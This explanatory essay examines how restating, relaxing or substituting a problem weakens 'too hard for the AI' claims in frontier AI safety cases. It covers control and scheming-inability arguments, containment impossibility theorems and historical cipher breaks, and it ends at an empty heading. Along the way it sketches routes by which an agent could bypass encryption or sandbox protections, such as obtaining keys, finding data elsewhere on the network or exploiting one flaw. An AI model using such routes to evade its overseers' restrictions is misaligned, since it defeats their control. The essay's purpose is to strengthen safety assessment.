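# When a task is assumed too hard for an AI: how restating the problem affects safety arguments

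## What it means to call a task too hard in a safety argument

AI developers sometimes defend releasing a system by arguing that it could not do serious harm even if it tried. Tasks they assume are too hard for the system include breaking encryption, escaping a restricted computing environment, and persuading people on a large scale. But a task's difficulty doesn't prevent harm if an easier task has the same effect. Reformulation means replacing a problem with another whose solution serves the same end. Whether a safety argument still holds after reformulation depends a good deal on what its author meant by "too hard".

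### Safety cases and the inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says the UK nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) links its spread to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that manufacturers who merely followed design rules never had to assess the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The developer must also state what "safe enough" means. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

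Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments open to an AI developer into four categories, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting (the robber is an infant who cannot walk).
- Control: the system could not cause the harm under the restrictions in force (the robber is in jail).
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but reliably will not (the robber is committed to obeying the law).
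- Deference: a credible AI adviser vouches for the system (the manager of a security firm gives an assurance that the diamond is safe).

An inability argument starts with a red team, whose members think like attackers and list the strategies by which the system or its users could cause the harm. For each strategy, the team designs a proxy task, a safe test that stands in for the dangerous activity. The system must fail these tasks even after evaluators have trained it on demonstrations of how to do them. This effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation. The developer must then argue that the system will keep failing for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the system and its users are. Clymer and colleagues concede that this last claim is hard to defend, since red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors".

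Inability arguments are common, though they often aren't called that. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a paper on cyberattacks from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument. Control arguments also depend on inability, because a restriction doesn't protect against a system that can get around it.

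An argument that a task is too hard for an AI also weakens as AI systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues think capability tests can give strong evidence, but rate their scalability "weak" because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. AISI's researchers expect confidence in the argument to fall as test results approach the danger thresholds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example that rests partly on the claim that the AI lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own aims. The paper already expects to drop that claim from any future version.

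### The archive, and the arithmetic of its cipher

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its network, which also holds an encrypted archive of personnel files. The company's safety case contains the line "this system cannot read this encrypted archive". The cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, with a 128-bit key, which is a secret string of 128 zeros and ones. The agent has a copy of the archive but not the key. In principle it could try every key, so the claim has to be about how much computation reading the archive would take.

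Computer scientists judge how much computation a problem takes by how fast the number of steps grows with the problem's size, usually written *n*. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as $n^3$. It is exponential if each unit added to *n* multiplies that number by a constant factor, as in $2^n$.

| *n* | $n^3$ steps | $2^n$ steps | Time for $2^n$ steps at a billion a second |
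|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 64,000 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 216,000 | 1.2 billion billion | 37 years |
| 80 | 512,000 | 1.2 million billion billion | 38 million years |

At *n* = 80, the polynomial method still finishes in about half a millisecond. At *n* = 9, however, the exponential method takes fewer steps, 512 against 729. A statement about growth is an asymptotic result. It describes what happens as *n* increases without limit and may imply nothing about the sizes people use.

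Cryptographers use the security level to measure how hard a cipher is to break at one particular size. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the government's cipher standards, calls this security strength. NIST's *security strength* glossary entry defines a cipher as having *S* bits of strength if breaking it takes roughly $2^S$ basic operations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would get through $2^{80}$ keys in two weeks, which helps to explain why NIST no longer regards 80 bits as sufficient. The same machine would need about 165 million years for $2^{112}$ keys and eleven trillion years for $2^{128}$.

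That exponent is an estimate based on the best known attack. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft NIST guideline, credits a 3,072-bit key for RSA, an older system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, with only 128 bits of strength, because known factoring methods are far quicker than trying every key. It adds that advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using one number to rate the strength of different types of algorithms.

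### Three meanings of "too hard"

In the strongest sense, "too hard" means that someone has proved the task impossible. Such proofs exist, each within a stated model of computation. In November 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n* by *n* table of numbers. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, according to these proofs, no circuit made of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with a number of operations polynomial in *n*. Anthropic's bound, the higher of the two, is $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$, which grows faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than the roughly $2^n$ operations that the best known method takes.

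Such a theorem holds only under certain conditions. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, for example, addition and subtraction are the same operation, so the permanent equals a related quantity called the determinant, which is easy to compute.

Nobody has a proof of this kind for AES. The archive depends instead on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that no feasible method solves the problem. The best-known hardness assumption is P ≠ NP, the belief that for some problems a computer can check an answer in polynomial time but cannot find one in polynomial time. *P=?NP* (Aaronson, 2017) surveys the reasons for believing this and why a proof is so hard to find. Aaronson's confidence in it has changed with events, falling from 97% to 95% in the autumn of 2026 and then rising to 96% after VP ≠ VNP.

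The refutation of a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, had lowered it. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a solver must set *n* yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of short conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted this with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*, and OpenAI also announced a refutation. This may have no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. Computer scientists call a method that is faster only on inputs too large ever to occur a galactic algorithm. A hardness assumption can therefore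 be false even if every puzzle anyone will ever pose remains as hard as before.

The weakest meaning is that the system failed when evaluators tested it. This is a fact about one system on one date, given a certain amount of elicitation, whereas a proof or a hardness assumption concerns the task itself and applies to any system. Clymer and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind elicitation by training are poorly understood. For example, a system might be able to do the task using a strategy that the demonstrations left out. They put more trust in a wide margin of safety, where the system fails even at much easier versions of the task. For the archive, a failed test adds very little because cryptographers already strongly expect the system to fail. Persuasion has no agreed mathematical definition, so there is no hardness assumption to use and the argument depends entirely on the tests.

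### The archive claim as a tree

A safety case breaks a claim like the one about the archive into sub-claims, all of which have to hold:

- **This system cannot read this encrypted archive.**
  - *Method*: no way of undoing AES without the key costs much less than $2^{128}$ operations.
  - *Computing power*: the system cannot perform anything close to that number of operations.
  - *Instance*: this archive is as hard to open as the rating of its cipher implies, and nothing short of opening it would be of use.
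  - *Route*: undoing the cipher is the only way to the contents.

The claim about computing power is about as safe as an engineering claim can be, because the computation would take eleven trillion years. Restating the problem does not affect this claim, but it does show that one of the other claims is false.

Restating a problem in different mathematics may reveal a faster solution. A much faster solution would falsify the method claim for this archive and every other file encrypted with the same cipher. Cutting the work from $2^{128}$ to $2^{120}$ operations would make an attack 256 times faster, but still too slow to decrypt the archive.

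Confidence in ciphers does change, and it was changing in December 2026. US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). A day later, NIST (2026) expressed continued confidence in its post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and, unlike AES, protect key exchange and digital signatures. But NIST called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate its projections.

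With a relaxation, the solver settles for an easier version of the problem that is good enough. Here the instance claim can fail even though AES keeps its full rating, because a problem that is very hard in its worst cases, or even in typical ones, can still be easy in the case at hand. Barker and Barker note that their estimates assume keys of the specified length, generated and handled according to the rules, and that "these rules are often not followed", so the real protection may be lower. The solver may also have a more modest goal than reading the files. Someone who wants to know only whether the company added files last night may get the answer from the archive's size and date. It would still be true that the system "cannot read" the files, but that claim would no longer serve the purpose the company wrote it for.

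In substitution, the agent reaches the same end through a different task, without solving the hard problem. If it obtains the key or finds the same records elsewhere on the network, the route claim is false and the strength of AES does not matter. Barker and Barker describe a mild form of this, in which a 256-bit AES key gives only 128 bits of protection if it is wrapped under a 128-bit cipher, because an attacker can attack the wrapping instead.

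Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, stated the general observation as a law in his Turing Award lecture: "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." He knew of no major security failure in which attackers had relied on heavy cryptanalysis, according to *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (Kabay, 2004). He also cited US wiretap figures for 2002, when state and local investigators met encryption in 16 of about 1,300 cases and it never kept them from the evidence they needed. These numbers fit the law, but they are small and old, and they concern police with legal powers that an AI agent lacks.

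The route claim is an example of a completeness claim, the often unstated assumption that the routes to harm listed in a safety case are all the routes that matter. Using a stronger cipher doesn't support this claim, and testing the agent with an encrypted file on an otherwise empty machine doesn't either, because that setup removes the other routes. In the structure that Clymer and colleagues set out, the same claim is part of the premise that the red team is good enough at finding strategies.

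Google DeepMind's published inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro has a similar structure. Its first premise is that a model with harmful aims of its own would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Its second premise, supported by proxy tasks, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) looks for defeaters, meaning reasons that undercut a claim. Against the need for stealth, it cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any concealment. The outage was an accident, so it does not establish that a model could cause such an outage on purpose. But it casts doubt on the inference from "lacks stealth" to "cannot cause severe harm", and a better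 stealth test would not remove that doubt.

A safety case may call a task "too hard" because of a proof, a hardness assumption or tests that the AI failed. Which of these grounds still hold when the task is restated, relaxed or replaced with another?

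## What complexity theory rules out and what it leaves open

Several writers have used computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, to argue that no intelligence can exceed certain limits. If they were right, a developer could base a safety case on one of those limits without worrying about how capable the next system will be.

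### The argument that hard problems limit any intelligence

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam argues against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a more intelligent AI, which designs another, each faster than the last. He supposes that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes work proportional to $N^2$. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor can design one only about 19% more intelligent than itself, and the gains keep shrinking, so all the later designs together never more than double the first AI's intelligence: $2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/4} \times 2^{1/8} \times \dots = 2$.

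Naam took his exponent from chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet chemists still can't solve the exact equations for more than a few electrons, and the work required by even their fastest approximate methods grows as $N^2$. No one knows whether designing a mind resembles simulating molecules, and Naam offers the comparison only as an analogy.

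Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI* that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. Walsh (2016) argued more carefully in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a computer whose speed grows exponentially still falls behind a problem whose required computation grows faster than that. He conceded that much of the theory is about worst cases and that AI researchers get by with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But heuristics have limits too, and Walsh expected some problems to remain too hard even for a superhuman intelligence that would settle for approximate answers. He thought machines would surpass people within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow.

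In a 2025 essay, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, the investment firm Pebblebed uses the argument to propose a safety measure in which engineers surround AI with obstacles made of hard problems, "boxes that no intelligence can escape".

Most of these writers leave steps out. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, filled them in before attacking them. Slightly condensed, they run:

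1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are in difficult complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems. (A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly.)
2. Agents can solve such problems only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
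5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run, even added up over many AIs.

It would follow that AI, however intelligent, changes little. Gwern accepts the logic but calls every premise questionable or false.

The inference from small problem sizes to small advantages is stronger than Gwern allows. If the work doubles with each unit of size, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets an agent handle only about ten more units. If the work grows with the cube of the size, the same increase lets it handle problems ten times larger. Gwern's objection holds for cubic growth but mostly fails for exponential growth.

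Gwern is more convincing about rewards, because small advantages compound. By their ratings, the 2016 chess program Komodo would score about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Over a five-game match, that becomes a 99.8% chance of winning if we ignore draws, as he does.

A safety case needs much less than the full argument, because it only has to establish that one named task is out of reach, not that AI will change little. It can therefore omit the premises about rewards. The remaining question is whether the task is hard at the size and in the form that the system will encounter.

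### What a solver gains by asking for less

A proof that a problem is NP-hard applies to methods that solve every instance exactly within a guaranteed time. Gwern's reply discusses what happens when a method drops one of these requirements.

A randomised method gives up certainty. It makes some of its choices by chance and may return a wrong answer, but repeating it makes errors rare. If a method misses a solution at most a quarter of the time, the probability that fifty independent runs all miss it is at most $2^{-100}$. Gwern remarks that after a few repetitions, an error is less likely than a cosmic ray upsetting the hardware. Randomness probably doesn't help much with NP-hard problems, though. Guerzhoy (2026, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*) points out that computer scientists widely believe, without proof, that randomised methods cannot solve all of these problems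 in polynomial time either.

Algorithms can often run much faster if they don't have to guarantee a running time. Quicksort, a common way of sorting lists, needs about $n^2$ steps in its worst case but only about $n \log n$ on typical lists. For a million items, that is about a trillion steps versus twenty million. Programmers use it anyway because bad lists are rare. Gwern warns that an adversary who can choose the list can force the worst case and tie up the computer, so good average performance protects much less against an opponent than against bad luck.

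A solver may also need to handle only instances of a special kind. SAT, the general form of the 3-SAT puzzle, is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and its answers are quick to check. But if each condition mentions only two variables, the puzzle becomes easy. "A or B" means "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A", so a solver can follow chains of these implications until it finds a contradiction or rules one out.

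Puzzles that come from practical work often have helpful structure, even when nobody can say exactly what it is. Gwern quotes the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen, whose program solved a benchmark problem about satellites by turning it into a puzzle with 19.89 million variables and 70 million conditions. The search took 14.5 seconds, whereas trying every combination of values would have taken $2^{19,890,000}$ steps.

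### The travelling salesman

The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once. It is NP-hard, and the number of possible tours grows faster than exponentially with the number of cities. For 85,900 cities, the number of tours has more than 386,000 digits.

Yet Gwern reports that researchers have solved an instance of that size exactly. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route, which is less than five extra kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre journey.

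A solver can limit how far a tour is from the shortest one without finding the shortest one. It drops some of the rules that a tour must obey and solves the easier problem that remains. No real tour can be shorter than the length this gives, so if a tour is 0.0474% longer than this lower bound, it is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest tour.

These results concern two particular maps. They don't show that every map with 85,900 cities is manageable, or refute Walsh's claim about the limits of heuristics, which has been proved for some versions of this problem. When only some towns have direct roads between them, deciding whether a round trip can visit each town once using only those roads is NP-complete. Suppose each road has a length of 1 and each missing road is given an enormous length. A method that always came within a factor of ten of the shortest tour would have to avoid the missing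 roads whenever it could, so it would answer the NP-complete question. For arbitrary distances, then, guaranteed approximation is as hard as the exact problem. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary geography, where going direct is never longer than a detour, so the missing roads can't have enormous lengths.

Gwern puts more weight on replacing the problem altogether. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. This substitutes a different problem rather than relaxing the original by giving up certainty, generality or exactness, and no complexity theorem covers such substitutions. A theorem on the difficulty of navigation is still true after the barcodes go down, but it no longer describes the robot's task.

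### The Ingenia theorem

A worst-case result is easily mistaken for a result about the case at hand. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) announced a formal proof that creating human-like AI is intractable. Their proof involves a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample pairs of situations and human behaviours from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, without noise or bias, and can use any machine learning method that exists or ever will.

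The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than random choice would:

$$p_A \ge p_{\text{chance}} + \epsilon(n)$$

In this formula, $p_A$ is the probability that *A* responds as a human might to a situation drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, $p_{\text{chance}}$ is the share of all possible behaviours that would pass as human in that situation, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Ingenia can sometimes fail, as long as the probability of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

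The proof links this task to another one, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives samples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and must determine which of two cases holds. It is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. An earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the samples several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. Whether that program beat chance would show which case held. Perfect-vs-Chance would then be easy, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

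Van Rooij and colleagues concluded from this that AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" whose errors nobody can keep small. They took the theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since real engineers have worse data than Ingenia.

Guerzhoy (2024) traced the flaw to the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a rebuttal that the same journal published in 2026. The informal argument treats $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured (people's chess moves follow the rules, for instance), and a method that learns it need not handle the arbitrary patterns in Perfect-vs-Chance.

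Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out too much. Its mathematics still works if human behaviour is replaced with the labels of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The theorem does support the claim that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn from examples, which researchers have known since the 1980s. The lower bound fails for the same reason. Although clean data makes Ingenia's task easier than the real one, having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder.

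The ImageNet example is enough to invalidate the proof, but, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, it doesn't show that machines can learn human behaviour. A valid proof that they can or can't would need a mathematical definition of "human-like". A proof of impossibility would probably also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, which may happen to suit the task.

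### Where the reply is weakest

Cryptographers have long known that hard problems can have easy instances and approximate answers, and they design ciphers with both in mind. So most of the shortcuts that work for the travelling salesman problem don't help someone decrypt a file without the key.

Considering the average case instead of the worst case doesn't make the key easier to find, because the key is random and the designers chose the cipher so that a typical key would be hard to find. Approximation doesn't help much either. A travelling-salesman tour that is 1% too long is still useful, but decrypting an AES file with a key that has one wrong bit produces gibberish, with no sign that the guess was close. A random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, and making a billion billion different guesses raises this to only about $2^{-68}$.

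Designers even try to prevent partial answers. Under a standard definition of security, an attacker picks two messages of equal length, receives one of them encrypted, and has to say which it is. If the attacker can do noticeably better than chance, the cipher has failed. The messages must be the same length because ordinary encryption doesn't hide length, so the size of the personnel archive remains visible.

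Special instances are the main relaxation left, and they arise when somebody generates or handles keys badly.

Gwern doesn't claim that ciphers are as easy to solve as sorting problems. His examples are mostly ways to get the data without breaking the cipher. They come from Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency, which intercepted computers in the mail and tapped the private cables between data centres. He concludes that the difficulty of factoring is often "among the least of the factors determining the security of a system". The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar argument. Its main claim is that complexity theory implies no practical bound on AI, but in the comments its author expects some ciphers to hold even against a superintelligence. The author doubts that this would limit such a system much, because it could get what it wanted in other ways.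 That is plausible for a system that can act freely in the physical world, but much less obvious for an agent confined to one company's network.

### Why NP-hardness does not make a cipher safe

Pebblebed's essay explains hardness through NP-complete problems and then presents cryptography as the engineering use of the same theory. This is a common confusion. Practical ciphers do not rely on NP-hardness, and NP-hardness would not be enough to make them safe.

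AES comes in a few fixed sizes, so a theory of how work grows with size doesn't apply to it. Factoring, the problem behind RSA, comes in every size, but most computer scientists doubt that it is NP-hard. A number's prime factors provide a quick proof that it has a factor below a given limit, or that it has none. If NP ≠ coNP, as is also widely conjectured, no NP-complete problem has quick proofs of both "yes" and "no" answers.

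NP-hardness would not be enough because it guarantees only that no fast method solves every instance. A cryptographer needs a quick way to generate instances that are nearly always hard, along with their solutions, which the rightful user holds. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP implies such a method exists. As far as anyone has proved, P ≠ NP could be true even if every problem in NP is easy on typical instances. In that case, every fast travelling salesman program would fail on some maps, but attackers could still break every cipher that depends on limited computing power. Aaronson's 96% confidence in P ≠ NP therefore doesn't carry over to the security of AES.

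Pebblebed's essay is right that a practical method for solving an NP-complete problem would break the ciphers in everyday use, because a computer can quickly check whether a guessed key fits. But a polynomial-time method can still be too slow to be practical, so even a proof that P = NP might not provide a way to decrypt the archive.

### Limits that no restatement removes

The security of one form of encryption, the one-time pad, does not depend on the attacker's computing power. The key is a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1, leaves the other bits unchanged, and never uses the key again.

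Suppose a message is encrypted with a one-time pad and an eavesdropper intercepts the result, 1011. If the message was 1100, the key was 0111, and if the message was 0000, the key was 1011. Each of the sixteen possible messages fits exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns only the message's length. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s. Restating the problem in other mathematics can't reveal any more. Guerzhoy uses the pad as an extreme example of something no system could learn to predict as long as the key stays secret.

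Encrypting the personnel archive with a one-time pad would make it provable that no method can undo the cipher without the key. But the key would be as large as the archive, and the company would have to keep it from the agent just as carefully. The one-time pad would also add no support to the claim that undoing the cipher is the only way to get the contents.

Undecidable problems are a different sort of limit. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly in a finite time. Alan Turing's example from the 1930s is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Suppose a program H solved this problem. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and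 stops if H outputs no. Given its own text, D would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that decides whether program *R* will do harm when run on input *D*.

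The proof that no perfect Harm function exists starts with any program *T* and input *I*. It constructs a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, in isolation, and then carries out a harmful act. The new program does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*, so a perfect Harm function would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The further conclusion that nobody can compute how to contain a superintelligence also assumes that it could simulate any program and would take in something as complex as the state of the world.

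The paper's title goes further than its proof. The proof does not depend on intelligence, and the same reasoning applies to the software on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and remain confident in them for all practical purposes. They say computability theory cannot answer whether a superintelligence would be safe in this practical sense.

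The proof shows that no inspector can be right about every program, but it doesn't show that an AI could break out of containment. An inspector could still stop every program he can't prove harmless, though he would also stop many harmless ones. The paper's definition excludes him because it requires the control strategy to let harmless programs run. Engineers can also write a program so that they can prove things about it, a practice called formal verification. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a superintelligence limited in this way couldn't help with epidemics or poverty. That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness and not part of the theorem.

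*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, reaches a similar view. It traces the containment result to Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they do. Brcic and Yampolskiy read results of this kind as ruling out only 100% guarantees.

A problem can be undecidable in general even though particular cases of it can be solved. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with the busy beaver, the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts. No program can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the best five-state machine known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and there were about 40 others that nobody had managed to prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and confirmed that the record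 holder was the five-state busy beaver.

No AI can find every security flaw in every program, and a safety case could cite a theorem that proves this. But an agent trying to leave a sandbox needs only one flaw in one program, and no undecidability theorem shows that finding one is too hard.

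## Historical cases in which a hard problem was restated and solved

When no theorem shows that a problem is hard, people judge it hard because many have tried to solve it and nobody has succeeded. Several such runs of failure ended abruptly after someone restated the problem. In five well-known cases from cryptography and one from biology, the solvers achieved their goal, but most of the general problems behind these cases are still hard.

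### The knapsack cipher

In 1976, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman devised one of the first public-key ciphers, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's published key but only the receiver can decrypt it. They based it on the knapsack problem, the task of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given target. The general problem is NP-complete.

The receiver starts with an easy list, in which each number is larger than the sum of all the numbers before it, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. Suppose the task is to find which of these numbers add up to 23. The 30 is too big, and the 14 must be included because the smaller numbers total only 12. That leaves 9, which is 7 plus 2. To disguise the list, the receiver multiplies each number by a secret multiplier, say 17, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a secret modulus, say 61. The receiver then publishes the resulting list, which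 is 34, 51, 58, 55, 22.

A sender encrypts the bits 10110 by adding the first, third and fourth numbers, which makes 147. The receiver multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17 because 17 × 18 leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing the result by 61 leaves 23, and the receiver solves the easy problem. An eavesdropper sees only 147 and the published list, and apparently has to solve a general knapsack problem. (Real lists had about a hundred numbers.)

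Adi Shamir at first found evidence that the cipher was secure. In *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)*, he argued that under certain assumptions, finding the hidden structure is as difficult as solving general knapsack problems. But in April 1982, after the cipher had lasted six years, he "caused a furor" by announcing a polynomial-time attack, according to Brickell, Davis and Simmons (1983) in *A Preliminary Report on the Cryptanalysis of Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystems*.

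Shamir's attack looks for a multiplier and modulus with nearly the same ratio as the secret pair the receiver decrypts with, because any such pair also turns the published list into an easy one. The first few numbers of the easy list are tiny compared with the modulus, so the first few published numbers confine the ratio to a narrow range. Finding the ratio becomes a problem in integer programming, the search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. Integer programming is also NP-complete, but this problem has only four unknowns, and Hendrik Lenstra had recently found a method that runs in polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed.

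Some of the press reported that Shamir had solved the general knapsack problem. Lenstra corrected this in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*, explaining that Shamir had solved only knapsacks with the hidden structure, and only most of those. For the general problem, Lenstra's method would be slower than trying every subset. Shamir didn't consider the unsolved cases a severe handicap, since a cipher is useless once attackers can break most of its keys. His attack worked only on the simplest of Merkle and Hellman's designs, but Brickell broke the iterated version in 1984.

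### RSA-129

In August 1977, Martin Gardner published a challenge from the inventors of RSA in his Scientific American column. They had encrypted a message using a 129-digit number and offered $100 to the first person to decrypt it, which in practice meant finding the number's two prime factors. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, had estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years. He assumed a machine that could multiply two such numbers and reduce the result in a nanosecond, a speed that still seemed fanciful in 1994.

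That April, Atkins, Graff and colleagues found the factors and read the message, which gave them the title of their paper, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. They looked for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number, instead of looking for a factor directly.

The number 1649 shows why this helps. Dividing $41^2$ by 1649 leaves 32, and dividing $43^2$ leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is $6400 = 80^2$. Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, the squares of 114 and 80 must leave the same remainder. Their difference is therefore a multiple of 1649:

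$$114^2 - 80^2 = (114 - 80)(114 + 80) = 34 \times 194$$

The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, and for 194 and 1649 it is 97. So 1649 = 17 × 97.

Mathematicians had known this trick for decades, but in 1977 they had no quick way to find enough useful remainders. The quadratic sieve provided one in the early 1980s. About 600 volunteers ran it on more than 1,600 machines and collected over eight million relations in less than 220 days. A parallel supercomputer then took 45 hours to work out which ones to multiply together. The first three combinations gave only the trivial answer, one times the number itself, and the fourth gave the factors.

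Faster computers explain only part of the difference from Rivest's estimate. Atkins and colleagues calculated that his imaginary machine, running another newer method, would have had a fair chance of finding the factors in two months. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than he estimated, entirely because of better mathematics. They also suspected that he had written one zero too many, but Rivest couldn't remember how he had arrived at the figure.

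RSA remained usable because the quadratic sieve's running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so users could defend against it with longer keys. Atkins and colleagues concluded that the 512-bit keys then in common use, about 155 digits long, were vulnerable to any organisation with a few million dollars and a few months. Because the 1977 estimate had been so wrong, they preferred not to make a firm prediction about 512-bit numbers. Another team factored one in 1999.

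### Factoring as the search for a period

Also in 1994, Peter Shor of Bell Labs showed that a quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time by finding the period of a sequence. For example, when successive powers of 2 are divided by 21, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then repeat. The period is six, so $2^6$ leaves a remainder of 1. Since $2^6 = 8^2$, the squares $8^2$ and $1^2$ again have the same remainder. Their difference is 7 × 9, a multiple of 21, and the greatest common divisors of 7 and 9 with 21 are the factors 7 and 3. Some starting numbers don't give a useful period, but a few random choices usually suffice.

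The connection between factoring and periods was known in the 1970s, but it didn't make factoring easier on an ordinary computer. For a 129-digit number, the period may have well over a hundred digits, and finding it is about as hard as factoring. A quantum computer can process many powers at once in a superposition, a combined state that returns only one result when measured. Shor used an operation called the quantum Fourier transform to make it likely that the measured result would reveal the period.

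Nobody could use Shor's quantum factoring algorithm to break encryption in 1994, because no suitable machine existed. But the security of RSA now depended on what engineers could build, and longer keys would no longer help much against a polynomial-time attack. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025, Gidney had lowered the estimate to less than one million, still far more than any machine had at the time.

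### Two candidates to replace RSA

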